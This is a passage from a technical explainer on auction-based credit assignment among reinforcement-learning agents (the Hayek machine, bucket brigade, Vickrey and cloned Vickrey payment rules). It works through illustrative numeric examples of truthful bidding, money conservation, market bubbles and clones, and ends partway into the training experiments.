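A newcomer wins an auction only by outbidding the incumbent, the agent that would otherwise have acted, so it can't directly lower the first payment. If the total reward doesn't rise, the newcomer's profit therefore has to come from other agents. Because trade is voluntary, no agent has to buy at a loss, but an agent can still lose business to a rival.

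The table below shows five cases with made-up numbers. In each, the incumbent's route would earn a reward of 10. In the first four cases, the newcomer collects the reward itself. In the last, it sells the next state to another agent for 15, although that state leads to a reward of only 3.

| Case | Incumbent's bid | Newcomer's bid | Reward after entry | Newcomer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate prices, better route | 10 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
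| Accurate prices, worse route | 10 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Incumbent underbids, same route | 6 | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Incumbent underbids, worse route | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Next state is overpriced | 10 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

The claim holds in the first two cases. The incumbent's bid equals what its route earns, so a newcomer that outbids it loses money unless its own route earns more.

When the incumbent underbids, a newcomer can profit by doing the same thing for a slightly higher bid. It can even profit from a route that reduces the total reward from 10 to 8. If the newcomer bids 7 where the incumbent bid 6, the previous owner gains 1 and the newcomer keeps 1, but the incumbent loses its profit of 4.

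This mistake can correct itself. The incumbent's route is worth more than the newcomer's, so the incumbent could raise its bid to 9 and win again. If its bid is fixed, a copy that bids more can take its place. But until then, the worse agent stays in control and has more money to reproduce with.

In the last case, the newcomer makes a profit because the next agent overpays. That agent spends 15 and gets back 3, so it loses 12. The claim assumes that agents make only profitable trades, which excludes this case. In a real run, the system has to reach that condition by bankrupting the agents that overpay. Once they are gone, the next bid should fall to about 3, and the newcomer will lose money too. This works only if the supply of agents that overpay runs out. The Hayek machine keeps creating new agents, but it limits the problem by making parents pay for their children's mistakes.

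Baum's 1996 version of the claim compared a newcomer's expected utility only with that of its direct competitors. If "utility" means an agent's own expected income, the overpriced state does not contradict that version, because the newcomer earns more than the incumbent. The later claim concerns the reward of the whole system, and it is true only when prices reflect what states lead to.

The members of the Emergent Epistemology Salon described a related problem, "agents with good insights but bad business sense". Suppose a newcomer finds a route worth 12 when the incumbent's is worth 10, but bids 13. It loses 1 each time and soon disappears, along with the better route. An agent has to be good at both acting and bidding to survive.

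Accurate prices also can't guarantee that the system finds the best plan. Imagine an economy that earns 5 by its usual route and could earn 20 by opening a locked door. This would take two new agents, one to fetch the key and one to use it. If the first arrives alone, it pays a little over 5 and fetches the key, but the established agents have no use for a key and bid only 3 for the new position. The newcomer loses money and leaves before the second agent appears. At best, then, the argument shows that a single useful change will pay for itself. The system may never make an improvement that requires several changes at once.

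Satisfying the three conditions also doesn't guarantee a large total reward. Agents that all bid zero and do nothing respect property rights and conserve money, but their total reward is zero. Their profits also add up to zero, as the equation requires.

### What happened when the rules were broken?

Baum and Durdanovic discuss several ways of breaking the rules, but they don't report them all in the same detail.

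Suppose three active rules in Holland's system share a reward of 12, so each gets 4. A fourth rule becomes active, and its action reduces the reward to 8, so each of the four gets 2. The new rule has gained 2, minus its bid, by making the system worse off. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, after a shared pasture that herders overgraze because each one keeps the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage.

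Baum and Durdanovic make this argument without giving results from a Hayek run with shared rewards. They point out that systems like Holland's rarely achieved stable chains of more than a few agents, while Hayek3 achieved chains of hundreds. This fits the explanation, but those systems also used different languages and bidding rules, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from sharing rewards.

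They see similar problems in living ecosystems, where nothing enforces property rights. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, list predation and parasitism among the pressures that drive biological evolution. An animal can do well by eating another without paying for what it takes. Evolution under such conditions can produce complex behaviour, but we have no reason to expect the organisms to cooperate on a task someone else has chosen.

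In another experiment, the researchers changed only Hayek3's rule for choosing the winner, which was now drawn at random, with each agent's chance proportional to its bid. Stewart Wilson had recommended this procedure in 1994 for a simplified version of Holland's system. Random selection violates property rights because an owner can no longer refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else. An owner that bids 90 against a single rival's 10 still loses the world one time in ten.

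Baum and Durdanovic report a score only for this experiment. The system never solved Blocks World problems with more than six blocks, even with the NumCorrect function, and it made no progress on Rubik's Cube. The normal version solved 100-block problems almost every time.

The drop is huge, but besides changing property rights, the experiment often kept the system from taking the action with the highest estimated value. If the best agent bids 100 and 999 others bid 50 each, the best agent wins only about one auction in 500. Even perfectly accurate bids wouldn't help much if a solution needed hundreds of good choices in a row. The result shows that the highest bidder has to win, but it is weaker evidence about ownership itself.

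The researchers also broke conservation of money in various ways, such as giving new agents money from outside the economy, and bugs in the code broke it more than once. The researchers report that the system immediately learned to exploit any way of creating money and stopped cooperating to solve problems. They don't give scores or the number of runs.

Suppose every new agent receives 200 from outside the economy, and one of them pays 150 for a worthless state. The seller keeps the 150, and the next newcomer arrives with another 200. Agents can then earn more by selling bad states to newcomers than by solving puzzles. In the normal Hayek machine, the newcomer's 200 comes from its parent, so whatever the seller gains, another agent loses. A second-price auction creates a similar inflow when the house covers the shortfall.

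The tax on computing time drains money from the economy. Baum and Durdanovic found that they had to keep it below 10⁻⁵ units per instruction, only ten times their usual rate, or the economy collapsed to "essentially random agents". They don't report the scores on either side of this threshold.

Such a small tax can matter because every agent has to run its program in every auction, including the ones it loses. If 1,000 agents each execute 100 instructions in each of 100 auctions, they execute 10 million instructions. At the usual rate, the tax comes to 10 units. At ten times that rate, it comes to 100, the entire reward for a 100-block problem, so agents that do useful work can't earn enough to cover their costs. These counts are made up, but the populations and rewards are similar to those in the experiments.

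Baum and Durdanovic call their results as a whole "powerful evidence" for their economic theory. The results are good evidence that an economy like Hayek's is fragile when its rules change, since several different changes all had the predicted effect. A low score is weaker evidence that a rule was broken. The reimplementation by Kwee and colleagues kept the same basic payments between agents, but its usual limit was about five blocks, no better than Hayek3's with random winners. However, the two programs used different languages, and only Hayek3 had NumCorrect.

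## What should an agent bid, and why would it bid truthfully?

A newcomer's profit matches its contribution only when the bids around it are accurate. A made-up task with two steps and a discount factor of 0.9 shows what accurate bids look like. It has two agents, Left and Right, which always move in the direction of their names.

| State | If Left acts | If Right acts |
|---|---|---|
| Start | reward 1, go to room A | reward 0, go to room B |
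| Room A | reward 4, end | reward 2, end |
| Room B | reward 6, end | reward 10, end |

At the start, Left's Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, because the best choice in room A earns 4. Right's Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to let Right act twice, even though Left's first move earns a larger immediate reward.

If both agents bid their Q-values, Right wins at the start with 9 against 4.6, and again in room B with 10 against 6. Baum remarked informally in 1996 that an agent's best bid should equal its Q-value. Chang and colleagues prove that if every agent bids its Q-value and the highest bidder always wins, the system follows the best policy. This is because the best policy picks the action with the largest Q-value in each state, and the highest bidder is the agent with that action.

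This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Left and Right both bid half their Q-values, Right still wins both auctions, because only the ranking of the bids determines who acts. The exact amounts matter when a bid also determines what the previous owner earns. The proposition also doesn't give any agent a reason to bid its Q-value.

### Why first-price bidders shade

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* writes a shaded bid as ξ · v, where v is the agent's value for winning and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. The winner's profit is (1 − ξ) · v, which shrinks to zero as the bid approaches v. A lower ξ increases the profit from each win but reduces the chance of winning.

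Suppose an agent values winning at 8 and thinks the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. A bid of b wins with probability b/10 and leaves a profit of 8 − b, so

expected profit = (b/10) · (8 − b)

A truthful bid of 8 gives an expected profit of 0. A bid of 6 gives 1.2, and a bid of 4 gives the maximum, 1.6. But if the agent expects the highest rival bid to be between 6 and 7, its best bid is 7. The right amount of shading therefore depends on what the agent believes about its rivals. Agents with different beliefs shade by different amounts, so an agent worth 8 that bids 4 can lose to an agent worth 6 that bids 5.

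Even if all agents shade their bids by the same proportion, the system can choose the wrong route. Suppose every agent bids 80% of its value, there is no discounting, and a five-step route ends in a reward of 10. The last agent bids 8, the one before it bids 6.4, and so on back to the first agent, which can sell the right to act next for only about 4.1 and so bids about 3.3. A rival that could end the task immediately for a reward of 5 bids 4 and wins, so the system earns 5 instead of 10. The shading has the same effect as an extra discount factor of 0.8.

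Competition limits how far agents can shade their bids. Baum and Durdanovic argue that evolutionary pressure makes Hayek's agents bid accurately, because other agents will outbid those that don't. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh go further and claim that, at equilibrium, each agent has an incentive to bid the state value. They don't prove this, but it is plausible in their design, which draws on a possibly infinite collection of agents. Whenever an agent bids well below what winning is worth, a similar agent can bid slightly more and still make a profit. This pressure is much weaker when an agent has few close rivals.

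### Why truthful bids are best in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, an agent doesn't need to guess what its rivals will bid. The agent in our earlier example values winning at 8 but doesn't know the highest rival bid, so we have to check every possibility.

If the highest rival bid is below 8, say 6, an agent that bids truthfully wins, pays 6 and earns 8 − 6 = 2. With any other bid above 6, the agent also wins and pays 6, so it still earns 2. If it bids below 6, it loses the auction and earns nothing.

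If the highest rival bid is above 8, say 9, a truthful bid of 8 loses the auction and earns nothing, as does any other bid below 9. To win, the agent would have to bid more than 9, and it would then pay 9 for something worth 8, a loss of 1.

If the highest rival bid is exactly 8, the agent pays 8 for something worth 8 if it wins. Its profit is zero whether it wins or loses, so its bid makes no difference.

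A truthful bid is therefore never worse than any other. The table compares it with a bid that is too low and one that is too high.

| Highest rival bid | Profit from bidding 7 | Profit from bidding 8 | Profit from bidding 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bid of 7 does worse than the truthful bid when the highest rival bid falls between 7 and 8, and the bid of 10 does worse when it falls between 8 and 10. Every other untruthful bid also does worse than the truthful one against some rival bid. Game theorists say that the truthful bid weakly dominates the others. "Weakly" means that it sometimes only ties with them, as in the top and bottom rows.

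The argument works for any value the agent places on winning, as long as that value doesn't depend on its own bid, its rivals bid without reacting to what it does, and it can pay. In the Hayek machine, an agent that values winning at 8 but holds only 5 would lose to a rival that values it at 6, even under second-price rules. Chang and colleagues avoid this problem because their theory puts no upper limit on bids.

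When all agents bid truthfully, the agent with the highest value wins. Chang and colleagues combine this with their proposition about Q-values in Theorem 5.2. If each agent's value for winning in each state is its Q-value, then the only dominant-strategy equilibrium of the second-price auctions produces the system's best policy. The winner's profit is

profit = its own Q-value − the highest rival bid

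and the losers earn nothing.

The theorem assumes that winning is already worth the Q-value to each agent, but an agent that takes the first step of a long task has received no reward yet. Someone would have to pay it an amount that reflects the rewards that follow. A designer who knew that amount for every agent and state could pick the best action without an auction.

### Letting the next auction set the value

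Chang and colleagues remove this assumption by letting the next auction supply the missing part of the value. An agent that wins in state s, acts, and produces state s′ now has the profit

profit = r + γ · (highest bid in s′) − (highest rival bid in s)

Here r is the reward the agent collects for its action, and the next term is its discounted income from selling s′. The sum of these two terms is the value of winning to the agent. The last term is the second-price payment for the right to act in s. Losing agents still earn zero. Chang and colleagues call a decision problem with these payments a Market MDP (Markov decision process).

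The formula contains only rewards and bids, so no one has to know a Q-value in advance. But an agent can't observe its reward or the next bids before it acts, so it has to learn to predict them. If an action has random results, the relevant value is the average over the states the action might produce.

Suppose both agents in the example bid their Q-values. Right wins at the start and pays Left's bid of 4.6. It collects no reward, and the highest bid in room B is 10, so its profit from this trade is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4.6 = 4.4. In the next auction, Right pays 6 and collects 10, for a profit of 4.

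This change also means that a truthful bid can differ from the agent's Q-value, whereas the two were equal in Theorem 5.2. A truthful bid equals what winning is worth to the agent, and that now depends on other bids. If someone bids 20 in room B, where the best possible reward is 10, going there is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to Right. A bid of 18 is truthful, but it is twice Right's Q-value. So the second-price rule can make truthful bidding worthwhile and still spread a mistake from one auction to the one before it.

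### Working backwards from the last step

Truthful bids equal Q-values at the end of the task, where there is no resale. In room B, winning is worth 10 to Right and 6 to Left because those are the rewards, which are also the agents' Q-values. The proof by cases applies directly, so each agent's dominant strategy is to bid its Q-value. In room A, the same reasoning gives bids of 4 and 2.

If the agents bid this way in the final auctions, room A will sell for 4 and room B for 10. Winning at the start, one step earlier, is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 to Left and 0.9 × 10 = 9 to Right, which are their Q-values. With these values fixed, the proof by cases applies again, so each agent should bid its own Q-value.

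A longer task only needs more repetitions. Once the bids at the next step equal Q-values, the highest of them is the state value V(s′), and winning now is worth

r + γ · V(s′) = Q(s, a)

where a is the agent's action. For random results, both sides are averages. The argument then moves back another step, until it reaches the start.

Chang and colleagues state in Proposition 5.3 that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid its Q-value. If all the other bids, now and later, are Q-values, no agent can do better by bidding something else. This part of the result doesn't require the task to end, because the formula above also holds at every step of an endless task.

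But bidding the Q-value is no longer a dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy must be best whatever the other agents do, including in later auctions. Suppose the highest bid in room B is only 3, although the room can lead to a reward of 10. Going there is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to Right. If Right bids its Q-value of 9 at the start, it wins, pays Left's bid of 4.6, and loses 1.9. If it had bid 2.7, it would have lost the auction and avoided that loss.

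The agents therefore depend on one another's competence, unlike in a single second-price auction. Right has to predict what the next state will sell for, though it doesn't have to know what Left will bid at the start.

### Which equilibria does the proof rule out?

The proposition is stronger for tasks with a finite horizon (a fixed limit on the number of steps). In these tasks, bidding Q-values is the only Nash equilibrium that survives "iterated deletion of weakly dominated strategies". This procedure removes every strategy for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better, then repeats the process with the remaining strategies.

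The first round removes every untruthful bid in the final auctions, including any bid other than 10 by Right in room B. Nobody can now expect room B to sell for 3 or 20. With resale prices settled, untruthful bids one step earlier become weakly dominated too, and the next round removes them.

This rules out the earlier bad equilibrium, in which an agent worth 1 bids 100 and an agent worth 2 bids 0. For the first agent, bidding 100 is never better than bidding 1, and is worse if its rival bids 50. Likewise, for the second agent, bidding 0 is never better than bidding 2, and is worse if its rival bids 1. Deleting all such bids leaves only the bids of 1 and 2, so the agent worth 2 acts.

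But a learning program may not follow this reasoning. Each agent would detect its mistake only if the other behaved differently. Chang and colleagues add clones partly to create the missing competition.

An endless task has no final auction from which to start deleting dominated bids, so a price can hold just because agents expect to resell at that price. For example, a task might have one state, no discounting, and three agents. One agent, Stop, can end the task for a reward of 3. The other two wait, which earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. If both waiting agents bid 5, the winner pays 5 and expects to sell the same state for 5. Neither can gain by changing its bid in a single auction, and Stop would have to pay 5 to collect 3. The task therefore goes on forever, and the system earns nothing instead of 3.

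A known last step breaks this pattern, because the final buyer would have nobody to sell to. Discounting also breaks it if the bids stay the same. With γ = 0.9, a resale at 5 is worth 4.5, so an agent that pays 5 to wait loses 0.5.

### When agents look beyond the current trade

All these results assume that an agent considers only its profit from the current trade and ignores how its bid might affect its profits elsewhere. Economists call such an agent myopic. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* names this as a condition of Chang and colleagues' result and lists its own reliance on myopic agents as a limitation.

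Chang and colleagues see short-sightedness as an advantage. The resale price already reflects future rewards, so each agent's learning problem is simple, with one bid and one profit at a time. Without this separation between steps, they write, we would face the much harder task of analysing the system as a repeated game, in which agents can respond to one another's past behaviour.

A designer can make the agents short-sighted by training each one only on its profit from the current trade. This is harder when survival depends on accumulated wealth, as in the Hayek machine. An agent that loses 1 on one trade but gains 3 on another as a result still gets richer, so selection can favour strategies that involve several trades. In a market open to agents from different owners, the designer may have no control over what they optimize.

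A longer view can change what an agent bids. Suppose that in room B Right now earns only 6 and Left earns 5.9. Right's Q-value at the start falls to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, still above Left's 4.6. But Left will earn almost nothing if the system goes to room B, because Right will win there. In room A, Left would win, pay Right's bid of 2, and collect 4. A forward-looking Left can therefore bid 6 at the start and pay 5.4, losing 0.8 on that trade. Its profit of 2 in room A is worth 1.8 after discounting, so it gains 1.0 overall. The system's total reward falls from 5.4 to 4.6.

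A clone of Left that bid truthfully would remove this incentive, because it would also bid 4 in room A and leave Left with no profit there. But identical agents that meet repeatedly have an incentive to collude. If two agents value winning at 8 and bid truthfully, the winner pays 8 and neither makes a profit. If they instead take turns bidding 0, the winner pays nothing and makes 8 each time. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* leaves resistance to collusion for future work.

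An agent that wins twice in a row can also influence its own resale price. In the original example, Right buys at the start and then wins again in room B. Its bid of 10 there sets what it receives as the seller, while Left's bid of 6 sets what it pays as the buyer. If Right bids 50 instead, its profit in room B is still 4, so a short-sighted agent has no reason to raise its bid. But Right's profit from the first trade rises from 4.4 to 0.9 × 50 − 4.6 = 40.4.

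This inflated price would also attract other agents to room B, even from states where they could do something more useful. In the Hayek machine, the same trick earns nothing, because an owner that outbids everyone pays its whole bid to itself. The trick works here because Right receives 50 as the seller but pays only 6 as the buyer, and the house covers the other 44.

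## Can second-price auctions conserve money?

Right's bid of 50 exploited the gap between the highest bid, which the seller receives in the Market MDP, and the second-highest, which the buyer pays. This gap exists even when every agent bids truthfully. The seller needs to receive the highest bid because, when bids are truthful, it equals what the state is worth. But a buyer that had to pay its own bid would bid less than it thought the state was worth.

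### Three payment rules

Chang and colleagues compare three ways of settling a sale:

- Under the **bucket brigade** rule, which takes its name from Holland's system, the buyer pays the highest bid and the seller receives it. This is the first-price auction that the Hayek machine uses.
- Under the **Vickrey** rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the highest. The house adds the difference.
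- Under the **credit-conserving Vickrey** rule, the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount.

The table gives the profit of an agent that wins in state s, collects a reward r, and then sells the next state, s′. Here b₁ is the highest bid in a state and b₂ the second-highest.

| Rule | Winner's profit | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | r + γ · b₁(s′) − b₁(s) | truthfulness |
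| Vickrey | r + γ · b₁(s′) − b₂(s) | conservation |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | r + γ · b₂(s′) − b₂(s) | correct value |

Chang and colleagues judge the rules by truthfulness, conservation of money and a property they call Bellman optimality, and each rule has two of the three. Bellman optimality means that when agents bid truthfully, the seller's income from selling s′ equals the value of that state, so winning the auction in s is worth the Q-value of the seller's action.

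The bucket brigade rule passes back the correct value only if agents bid truthfully, and it gives them a reason not to.

### One task under each rule

A made-up task with two states and no discounting shows what is lost when each property is missing. Agents L and R can act only in the first state, and F and G only in the second.

| State | Agent | What its action does | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
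| First | L | reward 7, end | 7 |
| First | R | no reward, go to the second state | 10 |
| Second | F | reward 10, end | 10 |
| Second | G | reward 6, end | 6 |

The best plan is for R to act first and then F, for a total reward of 10.

Under the Vickrey rule, F bids 10 in the second state and G bids 6. F wins, pays 6, collects 10, and makes a profit of 4. R receives 10 for the second state, so winning in the first state is worth 10 to R. It outbids L, pays L's bid of 7, and makes a profit of 3. The system earns 10, as it should. But F paid 6 and R received 10, so the house has to add 4.

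The house can afford this because it also collects the first payment of 7, but in some other tasks it can't. Suppose five agents act in turn to earn a reward of 10, and none of them has a rival, so the second-highest bid is always 0. Each agent pays nothing, but the first four each sell their state for 10, so the house pays out 40 to support a task worth 10. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* describes the subsidies under this rule as theoretically unbounded and gives this as one reason to prefer first-price payment.

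In a simulation, the auction operator's money is only a number in the agents' training signal, so nobody goes bankrupt, but the operator of a market between real owners would have to supply actual money.

Under the credit-conserving rule, F still bids 10 and pays 6, but R now receives only 6. Winning in the first state is therefore worth 6 to R, so R bids 6. L bids 7, wins, pays 6, and ends the task for a reward of 7. Every bid is truthful and the house adds no money, but the system earns 7 when it could have earned 10.

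F and R would both gain if F paid 8 for the second state. R could then outbid L, pay 7, and keep 1, while F would keep 2. But F can't choose to pay 8, because G's bid sets F's price, even though G never gets to act.

This loss compounds on longer routes. If the runner-up always values winning at 80% of what the winner does, the price of a state falls by a fifth with each step back from the reward. The same decline occurs when all agents shade their bids to 80%. Chang and colleagues built the Duality environment to show a similar failure in an endless task. Without clones, truthful bidding under the credit-conserving rule can keep the system in one state forever, even though it would earn more by alternating between two.

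The bucket brigade rule does well in the made-up task if everyone bids truthfully. F pays 10, R receives 10 and bids 10, and the system earns 10 without money from the house. But F makes no profit. If it knows G won't bid above 6, it can bid 6.01 and hope to keep 3.99. R's resale price then falls to 6.01, so L outbids R in the first state and the system earns 7 again. F gets nothing, because R never has a state to sell to it.

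### Market bubbles

A subsidy from the house also removes the penalty for bidding too much. Suppose F bids 20 in the second state. Under the Vickrey rule it still wins, pays G's bid of 6, and makes a profit of 4, the same as with a bid of 10. But R now receives 20, so a truthful R bids 20 in the first state. If L's action earned 15 instead of 7, R would outbid it, and the system would earn 10 instead of 15.

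Chang and colleagues call such inflated prices market bubbles. F has no reason to correct its bid, because the house pays for the overbid. Under the bucket brigade rule, F would pay 20 for a reward of 10 and lose 10. Under the credit-conserving rule, R would receive G's bid of 6 whether or not F overbid.

A bubble can also sustain itself. Suppose a task has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of 0.9. An agent called Forth moves the system from A to B, and another called Back moves it from B to A. Neither earns any reward. A third agent, Stop, can end the task from either state for a reward of 3.

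Suppose Forth and Back each bid 10 and Stop bids 3. The winner of each auction pays 3 but the seller receives 10, so the house adds 7 at every sale. Each winner then sells the next state for 10, which is worth 9 after discounting, and makes a profit of 6. Stop could win only by paying 10 for a reward of 3. No agent can gain by changing its bid in a single auction, so the system goes back and forth forever and earns no reward.

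Discounting doesn't end this bubble, because Forth and Back pay only Stop's bid. It did end the one in which two waiting agents both bid 5, because each had an equal rival and so paid the full inflated price, which lost it money once the resale was discounted.

Chang and colleagues warn of the same danger in their Chain environment, a row of states with a reward at one end. They write that without conservation, the system may move back and forth along the row and never reach the goal.

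Conservation makes bubbles harder to sustain because the buyer itself has to pay the inflated price. Bubbles are still possible, since the buyer may find another agent that overpays.

### Why two equal bids solve the problem

The three properties also conflict under other payment rules. A derivation, which doesn't come from Chang and colleagues, shows why. Suppose the highest bidder always wins, losers pay nothing, and the highest rival bid is 6.

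For bidding to be truthful, the price can't depend on the winner's bid, or the winner would adjust that bid to get a better price. The price also can't be below 6, the second-highest bid. If it were 5, an agent that values winning at 5.50 would bid over 6 to get the state for 5. If the price were above 6, say 8, an agent that values winning at 7 would win with a truthful bid and pay 1 more than the state is worth to it, so it would do better to bid below 6 and lose the auction. Only a price of 6 gives no agent a reason to misstate its value.

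Truthfulness therefore requires the buyer to pay the second-highest bid, while correct value requires the seller to receive the highest. Conservation requires these amounts to be equal, so a rule can have all three properties only when the two highest bids are the same.

Chang and colleagues make them the same by giving every agent at least one clone, and they call the result the cloned Vickrey society.

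The made-up task now has eight agents. F and its clone both bid 10 in the second state, so the winner pays 10 and the seller receives 10. Winning in the first state is therefore worth 10 to R and its clone, so both bid 10. One of them wins and pays 10, and L's bid of 7 loses. The system earns 10, the house adds nothing, and all three payment rules produce the same payments.

Every agent's profit is zero. Because the resale prices cancel, total profit equals the reward of 10 minus the first payment of 10, so the house collects everything the system earns. This doesn't matter if a program uses profit only as a training signal, but no owner who wanted to make money would choose to clone an agent.

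Only F needs a clone in this example. If F alone had one, R could sell the second state for 10, outbid L, pay 7, and keep 3. But a designer would have to know a good deal about the best plan to know which agents need clones, so it is safer to clone them all. The rival doesn't have to be an exact copy of F, because under the credit-conserving rule R wins as long as some agent other than F bids more than 7 for the second state.

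### Lemma 5.4 and Theorem 5.5

Chang and colleagues state in Lemma 5.4 that when every agent has a clone and all agents bid their Q-values, the current winner receives exactly what the next winner pays for the next state.

Clones by definition act in the same way, so they have the same Q-value in every state. The agent with the highest Q-value in s′ bids V(s′), and so does its clone. The two highest bids are therefore equal, and the gap between them is zero.

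Theorem 5.5 combines this lemma with Proposition 5.3, the earlier result that bidding Q-values is a Nash equilibrium. In the cloned Vickrey society, this is still an equilibrium, and the winner also pays exactly what it bid. Its expected profit is

r + γ · V(s′) − V(s) = 0

which is the definition of the state value, rearranged.

Theorem 5.5 establishes only a Nash equilibrium, and clones don't remove the risk that later agents bid too little. Chang and colleagues overstate this result in their plain-language account, where they call it a dominant-strategy equilibrium. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) also overstate it in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, where they write that the auction gives each agent an incentive to bid its Q-value whatever strategies the others use.

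The lemma also applies only once the agents reach the equilibrium. During training, Chang and colleagues' agents draw their bids from a probability distribution, so two clones with the same settings usually make different bids. The payment rule therefore still matters.

Suppose two clones value winning at 10, and each bids a random amount between 9 and 11. If no other agent bids that high, the higher of their bids averages 10.33 and the lower 9.67. Under the Vickrey rule, the seller receives 10.33 on average and the house adds 0.67. If the agents one step earlier bid with the same spread around 10.33, their state sells for 10.67 on average. Six sales back from the reward, the average price is 12, although the state leads to a reward of only 10. Under the credit-conserving rule, the error runs the other way, and the price falls to 8. (These figures ignore discounting and come from the made-up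 spread of bids, not from an experiment.)

### Do clones remove the bad equilibria?

Chang and colleagues argue that clones also add the competition that was missing when one agent valued winning at 1 but bid 100, and the other valued it at 2 but bid 0.

Theorem 5.5 can't confirm this, because it shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't rule out bad ones. The checks below are our own derivations from the auction's payment rules, not findings of the paper. The answer depends on how the clones choose their bids.

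Suppose one agent, Low, values winning at 1 and another, High, values it at 2. First, suppose each has a separate clone that chooses its own bid. Low bids 100 and the other three agents bid 0, so Low wins, pays 0, and makes a profit of 1. To win, any other agent would have to pay 100 for something worth 1 to Low's clone and 2 to High and its clone. No agent gains by changing its bid, so the bad equilibrium survives. A clone is an effective rival only if it bids close to its value.

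Separate clones can also bid too little. In the earlier task with eight agents, suppose F lowers its bid from 10 to 5 while its clone still bids 10. F made no profit before and makes none now, and it has no reason to raise its bid again, because it could win only by paying its clone's bid of 10 for a reward of 10. But the second-highest bid in the second state is now G's 6. Under the credit-conserving rule, R can resell for only 6, so L wins in the first state and the system earns 7 again. Some randomness in the bids would help to undo the damage, because F could profit by bidding truthfully if its clone's bid sometimes dropped below 10.

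The result is different if each agent and its clone share one bidding rule and so always make the same bid. If Low and its clone both bid 100, the winner pays 100 for something worth 1 and loses 99. Either would do better by bidding less, and because they share a rule, both bids fall together.

Once their bids have fallen to 1 or less, High can outbid them at a profit. High and its clone then compete with each other. If both bid 1.50, the one that loses the tie could bid slightly more, pay 1.50, and gain 0.50. This pressure stops only when both bid 2. The system then takes High's action, and the price equals what winning is worth.

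Shared bidding also ends the bubble between Forth and Back. If Forth and its clone both bid 10, the winner pays 10 for a resale worth 9 and loses 1. But with no discounting and no final step, the resale is worth the full 10, so the winner breaks even and the bubble can continue.

Chang and colleagues normally use shared bidding. In 2021, they wrote that each agent "bids twice", because the same parameters produce both the highest and the second-highest bid. They had also tried clones with separate parameters in their 2020 work.

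Sharing a rule could lead an agent and its clone to shade their bids, as in a first-price auction, because the clone's bid sets the winner's price. Suppose training moved both bids together and kept whichever bid made the winner the most money. If Low and its clone bid 1, High and its clone could both bid 1.01, and the winner would pay 1.01 and keep 0.99.

The incentive to bid truthfully remains only if training evaluates a change in one clone's bid while the other's stays fixed. The 2020 paper's method comes close to this because it trains each agent on its own profit and treats the other bids as part of the environment.

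### When the seller bids in the next auction

Right's trick of bidding 50 in room B, for a reward of 10, depended on being both seller and buyer there.

A separate clone that bids its Q-values makes the trick less profitable but doesn't prevent it. Right then pays the clone's bids, which are 9 at the start and 10 in room B. It breaks even on the second trade but makes 0.9 × 50 − 9 = 36 on the first, and the house adds 40. This doesn't contradict Theorem 5.5, which assumes that agents consider one trade at a time.

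If the clone shares Right's bidding rule, it bids 50 in room B too. Right then pays 50 for a reward of 10. This loss of 40, worth 36 after discounting, cancels the gain from the first trade.

Under the credit-conserving rule, the trick fails even without clones. Whether Right bids 10 or 50, it receives Left's bid of 6 when it sells and pays the same 6 when it buys. Its own bid can't raise its resale price as long as it wins both auctions.

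The same difference matters if one person owns several agents. Under the Vickrey rule, an owner of both R and F could have F bid 100 in the second state. F would still pay G's bid of 6, R would receive 100, and the house would have to add the other 94. Under the credit-conserving rule, R would receive 6 however much F bid.

But a seller can influence the credit-conserving price by making the second-highest bid in the next auction. Suppose R also bids 9 in the second state, where it can do nothing useful. F still wins with its bid of 10 but now pays 9, and R receives 9 instead of 6. R's bid works like a reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept.

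In this case the system benefits as well. The first state is now worth 9 to R, so it outbids L, pays 7, and makes a profit of 2. F makes a profit of 1, and the system earns 10 without any clones or money from the house.

An agent trained only on its profit from the current trade wouldn't learn to do this, because its bid in the second auction earns it money only through the earlier sale. The tactic is also risky. If F bid 8 instead of 10, R would win the second auction with its bid of 9 and buy back a state it can't use, after paying 7 to reach it.

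## Do agents learn the right bids, and is this more than ordinary value learning?

The proofs about the cloned Vickrey society concern agents that already bid their Q-values. In practice, agents start with arbitrary bids and have to learn from the money they make or lose. Chang and colleagues trained such agents on five tasks to see whether they learn to bid their Q-values.

### How the agents learn to bid

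Each agent has a neural network that takes the state as input and returns the two parameters of a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. The agent draws its bid from this distribution. Since no bid can exceed 1, the researchers scaled the rewards so that total rewards also fit in this range. Giving each clone its own network, instead of letting it share the original agent's, made little difference to performance.

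Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method for policies that sample their choices from a probability distribution, trains the networks. After a batch of trials, it compares each result with a second network's prediction and makes choices more likely if they did better than predicted. It also limits how far one batch can change the probabilities, because a large change after a few lucky trials can ruin a policy.

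PPO usually trains one policy to increase the total reward. Here each agent chooses a bid, and its payoff is its profit from that trade alone. Each agent therefore faces a contextual bandit problem, in which it sees a situation, makes one choice, and gets one payoff.

A losing agent gets zero whatever it bid, so an agent that always loses never finds out what it would have earned by winning. Random bids help because even an agent with a low average bid sometimes wins.

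### The four-armed bandit

In the task with one state and rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a truthful agent bids its reward. The researchers compared the cloned Vickrey society with three systems that had no clones. One used first-price payment, another used second-price payment, and in the third the winner kept its reward and paid nothing. To let weaker agents win sometimes, the program randomly left out some agents in each round but always kept at least two.

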